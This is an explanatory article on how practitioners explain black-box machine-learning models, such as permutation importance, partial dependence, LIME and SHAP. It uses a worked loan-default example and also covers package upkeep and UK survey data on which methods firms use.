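# What practitioners use to explain black-box machine-learning models, and how the choice changes with data and model complexity

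## Black-box models, explanations and two kinds of complexity

Machine learning builds a predictive model by fitting it to past examples instead of having people write its rules by hand. Some models are short enough to read, but many of the most accurate ones combine hundreds of decision trees or millions of numerical weights, and a person looking at them cannot follow how an input leads to an output. Such a model is called a black box. Practitioners, the people who build, check or maintain models for work, often have to explain a black box's outputs anyway, whether to find a bug, satisfy a regulator or tell a customer why the bank turned them down. The field that develops methods for this is called explainable AI, or XAI. It began with the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, which used hand-written rules. Islam, Eberle and colleagues (2021) report in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence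 Approaches* that the current wave of tools began around 2015.

### A loan model that people can read, and one that they cannot

Suppose a bank wants to predict which loan applicants will default. It has a table of past borrowers with one row per person and three features, or input variables: the number of late payments in the last two years, the debt ratio (the share of monthly income that goes to debt repayments) and yearly income. A fourth column records who defaulted. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) notes that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, used two of these features, debt ratio and the number of late payments, among the inputs to a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability. FICO gave interpretability as a reason for choosing this model.

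The bank's first model is a short decision tree, a set of yes/no tests that sorts applicants into four groups.

| Late payments | Next test | Predicted chance of default |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more | Debt ratio above 40% | 30% |
| Two or more | Debt ratio 40% or below | 12% |
| Fewer than two | Income below $30,000 | 8% |
| Fewer than two | Income $30,000 or more | 2% |

An applicant with three late payments, a debt ratio of 45% and an income of $52,000 lands in the top row, and the model returns 30%. A reader can see that income played no part and that a debt ratio of 39% would have lowered the figure to 12%. Islam and colleagues grew a similar tree from the records of Freddie Mac, a US mortgage company. One of its branches is a plain rule that predicts default for any borrower with a credit score of 748 or less and any payment delinquency.

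Now the bank switches to gradient boosting because it predicts defaults more accurately. Gradient boosting also uses small decision trees, but it fits them one at a time, each to the errors left by the trees before it. The bank's model has 500 trees. To score an applicant, it runs the applicant's three values through every tree, adds up the 500 outputs, and converts the total into a probability.

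Each of these trees is readable, but their sum is hard to interpret. With three tests on every path, a single prediction takes 1,500 comparisons. Income may appear in hundreds of trees with hundreds of cut-offs, often below a test on late payments or debt ratio, so its effect on the score depends on those two values. Tree 312 describes the errors of the 311 trees before it, not the applicants themselves. An analyst could do the arithmetic by hand for the same applicant and arrive at 34% without understanding the reason for it.

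Lipton's strictest test of a readable model is whether a person can work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. Readability then depends more on a model's size than on its type. A very deep decision tree fails the test, and Lipton suggests that a compact neural network could be more transparent than such a tree. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of readable models, limits the depth of its standard decision trees for this reason.

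A large number of trees does not by itself make a model a black box either. The textbook chapter *Methods Overview* points out that boosted trees with only one test each are roughly a sum of one-variable curves. If the bank's 500 trees were like this, its analyst could merge all the trees that test income into one curve, do the same for late payments and debt ratio, and read three charts instead. The bank's model is a black box because its trees combine features. An interpretable model is one simple enough to read directly, such as the four-row tree or those three charts.

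### Explaining the model from outside

The bank can keep its 500 trees and explain the model's behaviour without inspecting them. It can use a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of a model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training. For example, the analyst lowers the applicant's debt ratio from 45% to 35%, keeps the other values the same, and records that the predicted chance of default falls from 34% to 19%.

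That is a local explanation, meaning that it concerns one prediction. A global explanation concerns the model's behaviour over a whole dataset, such as how much its accuracy depends on late payments across all of the bank's applicants. The two can differ without either being wrong. For example, late payments may matter most overall, while an applicant with no late payments gets a high score entirely because of debt ratio.

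Methods also differ in how much access they need. A model-agnostic method needs only the model's inputs and outputs. In permutation importance, for example, the analyst shuffles the late-payments values among applicants and measures how much accuracy the model loses. This works even on a model that the bank rents from a vendor and cannot inspect. A model-specific method uses the inner structure of one kind of model, for instance by adding up how much the tests on income improved the fit across the 500 trees. *Transparent AI* (2025) rates model-specific methods as generally more precise and model-agnostic ones as more widely applicable. *Methods Overview* adds that a team can keep its model-agnostic tool when it replaces its model. A team that moves to a more complex model therefore has one less reason to change tools.

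Scope, access and whether the explanation comes from the model itself or from a later procedure all vary independently. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), which covers models that analyse tissue images, makes this point, though it notes that most methods in its field are post-hoc, model-specific and local. Adding up the tests on income is model-specific but global.

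Feature attribution, a common form of explanation, gives each feature a number for its share in an output. For the applicant at 34%, it might start from an average risk of 10%, add 14 points for late payments and 11 for debt ratio, and subtract 1 for income. SHAP and LIME both compute numbers of this kind.

A loan officer would find those numbers sensible, but they may not match what the model computes. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) calls this match faithfulness and distinguishes it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. It gives the example of a judge who assumes the explanation of a predicted reoffence shows the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that situation. In the bank, an unfaithful explanation could attribute the score to late payments when the trees had used income, which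 tends to be lower among people who pay late. An applicant who then paid on time for a year would get much the same score.

This cannot happen with the four-row tree, because the path through the tree is the computation. Explanations of a black box have to be checked, and only indirectly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers assess the faithfulness of language-model explanations through proxies, which rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. One simple check is to compare a readable model's outputs with those of the black box it imitates. In *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018) call the accuracy of this imitation fidelity. High fidelity does not guarantee that the two models use the same features. A short tree could agree with the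 boosted model on 95% of applicants while testing debt ratio where the boosted model uses income, provided the two features are correlated.

Faithfulness is also separate from accuracy. If the 500 trees have learned a mistake from the data, a faithful explanation reproduces it, which is what an analyst looking for bugs needs.

### Complex data and complex models

Data complexity is a property of the dataset that exists before any model is trained on it. It depends on the number of features, their correlations and interactions, the balance of classes, and the type of data. The bank's data becomes more complex if it buys 300 more columns on each applicant, many of them near-copies of one another. The data is also more complex if a high debt ratio is risky only at low incomes (an interaction), if only three in a hundred borrowers default (an imbalance), or if the bank starts collecting letters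 from applicants as well as numerical data.

Lorena, Garcia and colleagues (2018), in *How Complex is your classification problem?*, draw on earlier work that traces the difficulty of a classification task to ambiguous classes, sparse data with many dimensions, and the shape of the boundary between classes. No model can avoid the errors that ambiguity causes. If two applicants have identical values in all three columns and only one of them defaults, any yes/no prediction will be wrong for one of them. Sparsity also affects explanations. Where the table has almost no similar past borrowers, the model's predictions are close to arbitrary, so even a perfectly faithful explanation describes a nearly arbitrary prediction.

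Model complexity is the size of a model together with how strongly its output depends on curved effects and interactions between features. A large model can behave simply. *Model Complexity of Deep Learning* (Hu, Chu and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes what a family of models can express from what one trained model computes, and cites several studies in which trained networks turned out far simpler than their architecture allowed. Likewise, if only late payments affect borrowers' risk, a model of 500 trees might compute little more than a single step up in risk. The trained model's behaviour matters more for explanations than its size does, and *Quantifying Model Complexity via Functional Decomposition for Better Post-Hoc Interpretability* (Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl, 2019) proposes ways to measure that behaviour.

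In the bank example, model complexity rose alone when the model went from four rows to 500 trees on the same three columns. Usually, though, data and model complexity rise together, partly because a model has to become more complex to fit more complex data. Hu and colleagues note that the same network ends up much less complex after training on classes that a straight boundary can separate than after training on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

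Data types also tend to come with particular model families. Learning algorithms can use tables more or less as they are, so a column called "debt ratio" can appear in a readable rule. Images and text first have to be converted into long lists of numbers, such as pixel values, that mean little to a person and are hard to use in a readable rule. Guidotti and colleagues observe that people then typically apply neural networks or other models that are hard to interpret.

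Tree-based models were for years the safer choice for tabular data. Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022), in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, compared them with neural networks on 45 datasets and found trees ahead on medium-sized ones of around 10,000 rows. Their experiments suggest two reasons. Neural networks tend to smooth over the jagged relationships in real tables, such as a risk that jumps at one income threshold. Tables also contain many useless columns, which hurt simple neural networks more than they hurt trees.

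That pairing has since weakened. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 models on 51 datasets. The best neural networks matched or beat boosted trees when several tuned versions were averaged. On small tables, the best performers were tabular foundation models, which are pretrained networks that can predict on a new table without further tuning. *Beyond IID* (2026) used 142 datasets and found that the pretrained models were competitive or better on tables of up to 100,000 rows. Boosted trees and conventional neural networks still led on larger tables and on grouped data, where a model must make predictions for a new group, such as a hospital absent from its training data. Based on a benchmark of 189 classification tasks, the blog post *When trees still beat tabular foundation models* recommends, as a more specific rule of thumb, pretrained models for tables below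 about 44,000 rows with few categorical columns and boosted trees for larger yes/no tasks.

If the bank's table has 20,000 rows, it falls on the pretrained side of that line. The bank could switch to a neural network to gain accuracy even though its data hadn't changed, and an explanation tool that relies on the structure of decision trees would then stop working. Accuracy benchmarks do not show how many banks have made this switch.

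### Three questions about tools and complexity

Three questions about explanation tools are easy to confuse, because an answer to one can pass for an answer to another.

- Which tools do practitioners use?
- How do explanations change as data or models grow more complex? They might become slower to compute, less stable or less faithful.
- Do practitioners change tools in response?

The first is about people, so the evidence has to come from surveys, interviews, published projects and code, all of which are partial. Surveys cover only the people who reply, and academic researchers may reply in greater numbers than analysts in banks. Public code leaves out whatever companies keep private.

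Experiments on models are needed to find out how explanations change with data and model complexity. A researcher can take a model whose workings are already known, add columns or interactions, and measure the running time and how closely the explanation matches the model. Studies with human participants would not settle the question because they mostly measure how persuasive an explanation is. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) notes that it is difficult to assess from such studies how well an explanation matches the model's reasoning.

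Sarkar (2022) argues in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* that an explanation compresses a model and people can absorb only so much, so explanations must leave out more as models grow. For example, the bank's attribution has three numbers whether it describes four rows or 500 trees. But Sarkar measures growth by the number of parameters, and a large model can compute something fairly simple, so how much a given explanation leaves out has to be measured case by case.

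To find out whether practitioners change tools as their data or models become more complex, researchers need a record of what the same people used before and after, or a comparison of people in similar jobs whose data or models differ in complexity. Ideally, they would also know people's reasons. A benchmark of explanation methods cannot supply this evidence because it does not record what practitioners use or why. Suppose a benchmark shows that an attribution method becomes unfaithful once a table has 200 correlated columns. The bank's analyst may never have heard of the benchmark, may know it well but keep the method because the auditors expect its charts, may drop 180 columns and keep the method, or may have stopped using it a year earlier because it ran all night.

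*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) observes that existing metrics mostly check explanations against the model's behaviour and leave out how well they communicate to the reader. Analysts who can't tell a bad explanation from a good one have little reason to switch methods.

Surveys can also mislead here. If people who work with images use different tools from people who work with tables, complexity may not be the cause. The two groups have different data and models, and some tools run only on neural networks, so the groups don't have the same options.

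## How the most used explanation methods work

Permutation importance, partial dependence plots, LIME and SHAP all run a trained model on altered inputs and compare the outputs. All four are model-agnostic, so the bank's analyst can use them on the 500 boosted trees. But they alter the inputs in different ways and measure different aspects of the model's behavior.

### Permutation importance

To compute permutation importance, the analyst needs the trained model, a table with known outcomes, and a score such as accuracy. scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance*, a page in the manual of a popular Python machine-learning library, gives the procedure. The analyst computes the score s on the intact table, shuffles one column, and computes the score again. Because shuffles are random, the analyst does this K times and takes the average loss:

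importance = s − (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_K) / K

Suppose the bank scores its model by how often it ranks a borrower who defaulted above one who repaid, and the model scores 80%. Shuffling the late-payments column five times lowers the score to 70%, 72%, 71%, 69% and 73%. The average is 71%, so the importance of late payments is 9 percentage points.

In scikit-learn's own example, a linear model of diabetes progression scores 0.356, the share of variance it explains in data held back from training. Over 30 shuffles of each variable, this score falls by an average of 0.204 for a blood measurement called s5, 0.176 for body mass index, 0.088 for blood pressure and 0.056 for sex. Results for the top two vary by about 0.05 from shuffle to shuffle, so a single shuffle could easily have put body mass index first. The four losses add up to 0.524, which is more than the model's score, so it would be wrong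 to divide 0.204 by 0.356 and report that s5 provides 57% of the model's accuracy.

Permutation importance shows how much a particular model's accuracy relies on a column. It doesn't show the direction of the effect, so a loss of 9 points could mean that late payers are riskier or that they are safer. It also doesn't explain any single applicant's score. According to the scikit-learn documentation, a feature with low importance in a bad model could be very important in a good one, and the choice of scoring metric can be critical when the classes are imbalanced. For example, if 3% of borrowers default, a model that never predicts default is 97% accurate, and shuffling any column leaves that accuracy unchanged.

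A column's measured importance also depends on which rows are used. If a column is important on the training data but not on held-out data, the model may have overfitted to it by learning quirks of the training rows that do not recur. Measured importance falls when another column is nearly a copy, because a model that loses one column can still use the other.

### Partial dependence plots

A partial dependence plot shows the direction and shape of a feature's effect. To draw one for debt ratio, the analyst sets every borrower's debt ratio to 20%, leaves the other columns alone, runs the model on the whole table and averages the predictions. Repeating this at 25%, 30% and so on gives a curve. If f is the model's prediction and the table has n rows, the height of the curve at debt ratio d is:

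PD(d) = [f(d, rest of row 1) + f(d, rest of row 2) + … + f(d, rest of row n)] / n

scikit-learn's *Partial Dependence and Individual Conditional Expectation plots* illustrates this with a boosted model of bicycle rentals, where the curve shows more rentals at higher temperatures. An analyst can also vary two features at once and plot a surface. In the bicycle data, humidity has most of the influence above 20 degrees Celsius, while both temperature and humidity matter below that. People can't read a plot with many more dimensions, so analysts usually pick one or two features that they already consider important.

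The partial dependence curve is an average, so it may not describe any individual borrower. Suppose half of the bank's borrowers have low incomes, and their predicted risk climbs from 6% to 26% as debt ratio goes from 30% to 50%. The other half have high incomes, and their predicted risk stays at 4%. The curve then rises 10 points, from 5% to 15%, although no borrower's predicted risk rises by that amount.

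Individual conditional expectation (ICE) plots deal with this by drawing one line per borrower instead of the average. The bank's plot would show a group of steep lines and a group of flat ones, a sign that debt ratio interacts with another feature. In the bicycle data, some temperature lines stay flat above 35 degrees while others fall.

Hall (2018) tested partial dependence and ICE plots together on simulated data in *On the Art and Science of Explainable Machine Learning*, a guide for practitioners. The true formula multiplied the square of one feature by the absolute value of another, so Hall knew the plots should show a U-shaped curve for the squared feature. Most of them clearly did. For the rows with the highest predictions, however, the ICE lines departed from the average in the middle of the feature's range, and the U shape broke down there. Hall recommends plotting both together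 because comparing them shows whether the average represents individual predictions.

Neither plot measures how much the model's accuracy depends on a feature, so a feature that the model uses badly may still have a steep curve. Both plots also treat the plotted feature as independent of the others, so when features are correlated, the analyst averages over borrowers who could not exist.

### LIME

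LIME, introduced by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) in *Why Should I Trust You?*, explains one prediction by fitting a small, readable model to the black box's behaviour near that input. Suppose the boosted model gives a new applicant with four late payments, a debt ratio of 55% and an income of $28,000 a 50% chance of default. LIME generates thousands of altered copies of this applicant and runs each through the boosted model. It then fits a weighted sum of a few features to the predictions, giving more weight to copies that resemble the applicant, and uses the coefficients of that sum as the explanation.

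Formally, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) · [f(z) − g(z′)]² + Ω(g), with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

x is the applicant, z is an altered copy, and f(z) is the black box's prediction for that copy. The simple model works on z′, a version of the copy reduced to yes/no components. The weight π(z) shrinks as the distance D between the copy and the applicant grows, and the width σ sets how quickly it shrinks. The penalty Ω(g) keeps the explanation short, and in Ribeiro and colleagues' version it allows at most K features. Searching every combination of features would take too long, so the algorithm first picks K features with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then fits their coefficients by ordinary least squares.

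The yes/no components depend on the type of data. For text, they record whether each word is present, and for images, whether each patch of similar pixels is intact or greyed out. For tables, the lime package can sort numerical columns into ranges, which gives components such as "debt ratio above 45%". For the applicant at 50%, LIME might return a starting value of 0.16, plus 0.17 for three or more late payments and 0.11 for a debt ratio above 45%, and leave income out. These numbers add up to 0.44 rather than 0.50, because LIME does not require the total to equal the model's prediction.

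The explanations can reveal serious mistakes. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. For one post, LIME highlighted the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The held-out posts had the same pattern, so relying on such words did not lower the classifier's measured accuracy.

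LIME users choose the distance measure, the width σ, the number of copies, the number of features K and how to cut columns into ranges. The width determines what counts as "near". With σ = 1, a copy at distance 0.5 has a weight of 0.78 and a copy at distance 2 has a weight of 0.02. With σ = 3, the weights are 0.97 and 0.64, so the distant copy counts two-thirds as much as the close one and the explanation describes a much wider region. According to a changelog reproduced in Safety CLI's *Lime*, the package scales its default width with the number of columns in the training data, so adding columns changes the width even if the user never touches the setting.

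Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to sampling noise, since distant copies have little weight. But *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that fitting a LIME explanation introduces uncertainty that users should not overlook.

A user can at least measure how well LIME's linear model fits. Hall did this for three predictions of a boosted model trained on the simulated data. The last column shows R², the share of the variation in the boosted model's predictions for nearby points that the linear model reproduced.

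| Position among all predictions | Black box | LIME's linear model | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.72 |
| Median | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| 90th percentile | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.40 |

At the 90th percentile, LIME's local model and the boosted model nearly agree on the prediction, but the fit around it is the worst of the three. The largest contribution in that explanation came from a column of pure noise. Hall could not tell from LIME alone whether the procedure had gone wrong or the boosted model had learned to use the noise. A bank would want to know whether the explanation or the model was at fault.

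LIME shows which features push one applicant's prediction up or down among similar inputs, using the user's definition of similar. The explanation doesn't carry over to other applicants. Some model behaviours also can't be captured however LIME is tuned. If a model classifies sepia-toned photographs as "retro", an explanation made of intact and greyed-out patches cannot express the reason. If the black box is highly nonlinear even close to the applicant, no weighted sum will represent it faithfully.

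### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP divides the difference between one prediction and the average prediction among the features, so that their shares always add up to that difference. It uses a rule from game theory that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for splitting a group's winnings among its members.

For the applicant at 50%, L stands for late payments, D for debt ratio and I for income. The predicted risk when only some of these three values are known is v.

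| Known features | v |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| L | 0.25 |
| D | 0.18 |
| I | 0.12 |
| L and D | 0.45 |
| L and I | 0.28 |
| D and I | 0.22 |
| L, D and I | 0.50 |

The total to explain is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40. One way to split it among the features is to reveal them in some order and credit each with the change it causes. If late payments come first, the risk goes from 0.10 to 0.25, a contribution of 0.15. If they come after debt ratio, the risk goes from 0.18 to 0.45, a contribution of 0.27. Since there is no reason to prefer one order, the Shapley value averages each feature's contribution over all possible orders.

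| Order | Late payments add | Debt ratio adds | Income adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, D, I | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| L, I, D | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| D, L, I | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| D, I, L | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| I, L, D | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| I, D, L | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Average | 0.215 | 0.150 | 0.035 |

The three averages sum to 0.40. The usual formula reaches the same result without listing the orders. For feature i among n features, it is

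φᵢ = Σ [k! (n − k − 1)! / n!] · [v(S and i) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other features and k is the number of features in S. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. For late payments this gives ⅓ × 0.15 + ⅙ × 0.27 + ⅙ × 0.16 + ⅓ × 0.28 = 0.215.

Lundberg and Lee prove that, once v is fixed, this is the only division with three properties. The shares add up to the prediction (local accuracy). A feature absent from the input gets a share of zero (missingness). If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are known, its share does not fall (consistency).

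SHAP and LIME both describe a prediction as a starting value plus one number per feature. A LIME-style weighted fit returns exact Shapley values if each set of k known features, out of n in total, gets the weight (n − 1) / [k(n − k) × the number of sets of size k]. With three features, every partial set gets a weight of ⅓, while the empty and full sets get infinite weight, which forces the fit to match their values of 0.10 and 0.50 exactly. LIME's usual weights come from a rule of thumb and do not produce Shapley values. KernelSHAP, the model-agnostic version of SHAP, uses the Shapley weights. It normally works with a sample of the sets because their number doubles with every added feature.

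The shares explain why this applicant's score is above average, but even with Lundberg and Lee's proof, they do not show what would happen if the applicant changed. Late payments add 0.15 when known alone and debt ratio adds 0.08, but together they add 0.35. The extra 0.12 comes from their combination, and SHAP divides it between the two features without showing that they interact. A model with no interactions, which added 0.215, 0.150 and 0.035 to a base of 0.10, would produce the same three shares. According to the table of v, hiding the debt ratio lowers the risk to 0.28, not to the 0.35 a loan officer might expect from subtracting the debt ratio's share of 0.150.

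The units also confuse readers. The shares are in the units of the model's output, here points of risk, not late payments or dollars. Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2023) warn about this in *Commentary on explainable artificial intelligence methods* and advise readers to focus on the order of the features.

### What "unknown" means in code

Most models can't make a prediction with a value missing, so the software fills the gap from background data, a set of rows that the user supplies, often a sample of the training table. To compute v(L), the program keeps the applicant's four late payments, copies debt ratio and income from a background row, and runs the model. It repeats this for every background row and averages the predictions. If four background rows give predictions of 0.12, 0.18, 0.22 and 0.48, v(L) is 0.25. For v(none), all three values come from the background rows, so the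 result is the average prediction for those rows.

This makes every SHAP value a comparison with whoever is in the background data. Compared with all borrowers, whose average predicted risk is 10%, the applicant's SHAP values must sum to 40 percentage points. They must sum to 46 points compared with approved borrowers, whose average is 4%, and to 5 points compared with past defaulters, whose average is 45%. All three explanations are correct, but only a reader who knows the comparison group can interpret them. Software may also drop some of the background data automatically. According to SHAP's *Release notes* (2026), version 0.52.0 was the first to log a message when the package does this.

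Lundberg and Lee's definition is stricter than this procedure because it averages only over borrowers who share the applicant's known values. Drawing the unknown values from all borrowers gives the same answer only if the features are independent. If they are correlated, the program pairs the applicant's four late payments with the incomes of people who always pay on time. An even faster shortcut replaces each unknown value with the column's average. This takes one run of the model instead of hundreds, but it also assumes that the model is linear. If the average debt ratio is 30% and the model's predictions jump at 40%, replacing an unknown debt ratio with 30% leaves that jump out of the calculation.

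The uniqueness proof identifies one division of the gap for a given v. Each way of filling in missing values produces a different v, so the proof does not show which way to use.

### Several meanings of "feature importance"

Practitioners often reduce a model's explanation to a bar chart of feature importance. "Feature importance" can mean a tree library's built-in score, permutation importance, or an average of SHAP values.

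The SHAP version averages the absolute size of each feature's share over all the predictions in the table. The first applicant, at 34%, has shares of 14 points for late payments, 11 for debt ratio and −1 for income. The applicant at 50% has shares of 21.5, 15 and 3.5. The averages for these two applicants are 17.75, 13 and 2.25. Using absolute sizes keeps positive and negative shares from cancelling out, but the averages then don't show whether a feature raised or lowered the predictions.

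Built-in scores are calculated from how the trees were grown. The R manual for XGBoost, a gradient boosting library, lists three, shown in the first rows below.

| Score | How it is computed | What a high value means |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency, or weight | Count of tests on the feature across all trees | The trees test it often |
| Cover | Number of training rows that those tests sort | The tests affect many rows |
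| Gain | Improvement in fit from those tests | The tests helped the model fit its training data |
| Permutation importance | Loss of score after shuffling | The model's accuracy relies on it |
| Mean absolute SHAP value | Average size of the feature's shares | It moves predictions a long way |

Packages even define "gain" differently. XGBoost's R manual bases it on the total gain of a feature's tests, while the manual of ELI5, a Python package for inspecting models, defines it as the average gain per test. Suppose the 500 trees test income 400 times with a gain of 2 each time, and late payments 50 times with a gain of 10 each time. Income then ranks above late payments on total gain (800 to 500) but below them on average gain (2 to 10).

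Tools also differ in which measure they report by default. ELI5 reports gain. XGBoost's plotting function counts the tests that use each feature, according to DevPath's *Feature Importance*, a page from a programming course. The same page mistakenly explains the plot's "F-scores" as F1-scores, an unrelated measure of a classifier's accuracy. CatBoost, another boosting library, has its own importance types, including PredictionValuesChange, according to its *get_feature_importance* page.

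These scores can differ greatly when a model has overfitted. Suppose the bank accidentally leaves a loan reference number in its table. Because each borrower has a different number, the trees can split on it in many places and memorise some of the defaults. The column's built-in scores will be high, and its SHAP values may be large because it affects predictions. Shuffling it in held-out data doesn't worsen the model's performance, because reference numbers don't help predict whether new borrowers will default. An analyst needs the SHAP chart to check whether the model uses the column, and the permutation result to check whether the column is worth keeping. The built-in tree score in scikit-learn is also strongly biased towards features with many distinct values, such as this one, according to its documentation.

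Each of these scores describes one trained model, and another equally accurate model may rank the features differently. Salih and colleagues trained four kinds of classifier on data from 1,500 people to detect past heart attacks. The classifiers had similar accuracy, and SHAP ranked the same three features highest for all of them, but the order of the remaining features varied. Body mass index came seventh in a support vector machine (which separates classes with a boundary) and last in a decision tree and a logistic regression. For one person, LIME showed alcohol consumption counting towards a heart attack in two of the models and against it in the other two.

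Fisher, Rudin and Dominici propose a way to report this spread in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018). They set a tolerance for error, consider every model of a given kind that stays within it, and find the least and the most that any of these models relies on a feature. In a simulated example with two features, models with similarly low error relied on the same feature to clearly different degrees. The range from least to most reliance shows whether accurate prediction requires the feature at all, which a single model's importance chart cannot show.

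### Counterfactual explanations and explainable boosting machines

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that changes the model's decision. Someone refused a loan may care more about what would have led to a different answer than about each input's share of the prediction. If the bank refuses applicants whose predicted risk exceeds 30%, its analyst can search for input values that lower the applicant's predicted risk from 50% to below that limit, and might find that a debt ratio of 36% would give 29%.

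Many different changes would usually alter the model's decision. Two fewer late payments might also be enough to get the loan approved, as might a slightly lower debt ratio with a higher income. The analyst has to define what counts as a small change and which features may change, since an applicant can't undo a late payment from last year. Counterfactuals don't measure how much each feature contributed to the original score. They also show what would change the model's prediction, which may not change the real outcome. For example, an applicant who reaches a debt ratio of 36% by borrowing from a relative might get the loan approved without becoming less likely to default.

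Explainable boosting machines replace the black box with an interpretable model. The model predicts by adding up learned curves, one per feature, and sometimes a few terms for pairs of features. Boosting builds the curves from small trees. CRAN's *Package {interpret}* (2026), which describes an R implementation, presents them as a modern form of generalized additive models, an older family of models made of such sums.

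To explain a score, a reader looks up the applicant's value on each curve. For a yes/no outcome, the curves use the log-odds scale, where 0 means a 50% chance and −2.2 means about 10%. If the bank's new model starts at −2.2 and the applicant's curves add 1.2 for late payments, 0.8 for debt ratio and 0.2 for income, the total is 0 and the predicted risk is 50%. As with the four-row tree, this explanation shows the model's actual computation.

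According to the developers' description on CRAN, the package is about as accurate as random forests and gradient boosted trees. This is a general claim, and a bank would have to test it on its own data. A model built from single-feature curves and a few feature pairs cannot represent a pattern that depends on five features at once. Switching also means validating and deploying a new model, whereas SHAP or LIME can be added to the one already in use.

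### Packages and their upkeep in 2026

Scikit-learn includes permutation importance and partial dependence plots. Practitioners can install separate Python packages to use the other methods or to get several methods in one package.

| Package | What it offers | Latest release | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| shap | SHAP values and plots | 0.52.0, 28 May 2026 | Active |
| InterpretML | Explainable boosting machines and tools for black boxes | 0.7.8, 17 March 2026 | Active |
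| dalex | Permutation importance, partial dependence and SHAP, with access to shap and lime | 1.8.0, 20 January 2026 | Active, mainly compatibility work |
| Captum | Attribution methods for neural networks built in PyTorch | 0.9.0, package record updated April 2026 | Active |
| ELI5 | Permutation importance and built-in model weights | 0.16.0, April 2025 | Quiet |
| lime | LIME for tables, text and images | 0.2.0.1, June 2020 | Dormant |

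The lime package is the clearest case of neglect. PyPI, the public index of Python packages, still listed version 0.2.0.1 as current in November 2026, and DepScope's *lime* dates that version to 26 June 2020. The project's code changed somewhat after that release, but ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, recorded the last change in July 2024 and listed 124 open issues. People and automated systems still download the package about 112,700 times a week, by DepScope's count.

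An old release of a fixed algorithm can work for years, but changes in the software around it can break it. For example, most entries since 2024 in the changelog on *dalex*'s PyPI page are fixes for new versions of libraries such as numpy, pandas and plotly. One of dalex's functions calls lime, so part of a maintained package depends on an unmaintained one.

ELI5 had no releases between May 2022 and March 2025, when an update added support for newer versions of Python and scikit-learn. Its PyPI changelog dates version 0.16.0 to 20 April 2024, but the year must be a typo for 2025, because the previous version is dated 6 April 2025 and ecosyste.ms lists the project's last code change on 20 April 2025.

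The shap project is much more active. It followed version 0.52.0 with a release candidate for 0.53.0, which NewReleases lists with support for test versions of Python 3.15. InterpretML put out four releases in February and March 2026, according to the dates on piwheels' *interpret-core* page.

Captum is for users of PyTorch, a library for neural networks. According to PyPI's *Model Interpretability for PyTorch*, its methods include integrated gradients, which uses the slopes of the network's output with respect to its inputs, as well as feature permutation and sampled Shapley values. It can also generate counterfactuals by searching for minimal changes to an input. Its developers have retired Captum Insights, a companion tool, but the package itself is current, with an update on 17 April 2026 according to Anaconda's *captum*.

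## Which tools practitioners use

People still download the lime package even though it is dormant, which suggests that a package's upkeep is a poor guide to its use. To find out what practitioners use, researchers have surveyed firms, interviewed people who build models, and counted traces of use on forums and code-sharing sites. All of this evidence suggests that SHAP is widely used. It is much less clear how widely the other methods are used, partly because "feature importance" means different things in different studies.

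### What UK financial firms report

Two UK financial regulators, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), surveyed financial firms about machine learning in 2019, 2022, 2024 and 2026. They published the latest results in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* on 26 October 2026. According to DIGIT's news report on the results, *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded and 105 of them completed the full survey. The report covers AI agents, suppliers and cyber risk but not explanation methods, so the latest available figures on those are from the 2024 survey.

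The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) surveyed 118 respondents, 75% of which already used AI. Among the firms using AI, 81% used some kind of explanation method. The most common were feature importance (72%) and SHAP (64%). Over half of firms used three or more methods.

The report does not state which group of firms the 72% and 64% are based on. About 88 of the 118 firms used AI, and about 72 of those used an explanation method, so the percentages could represent quite different numbers of firms.

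| If the shares are of | Firms using feature importance | Firms using SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| All 118 respondents | 85 | 76 |
| Firms that use AI (about 88) | 64 | 57 |
| Firms that use an explanation method (about 72) | 52 | 46 |

About half or more of the AI-using firms in this sample had someone using SHAP in 2024. The exact share depends on which firms the report's percentages cover. They probably cover all the firms that use AI, because the report gives them directly after a sentence about those firms, and in that case SHAP's share is 64%. If they cover only the firms with an explanation method, SHAP's share of AI-using firms is 52%. They can't cover all 118 respondents, because then more firms would use feature importance than use any method at all.

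I would put less weight on the order of the two methods, since the gap between them is only six or seven firms.

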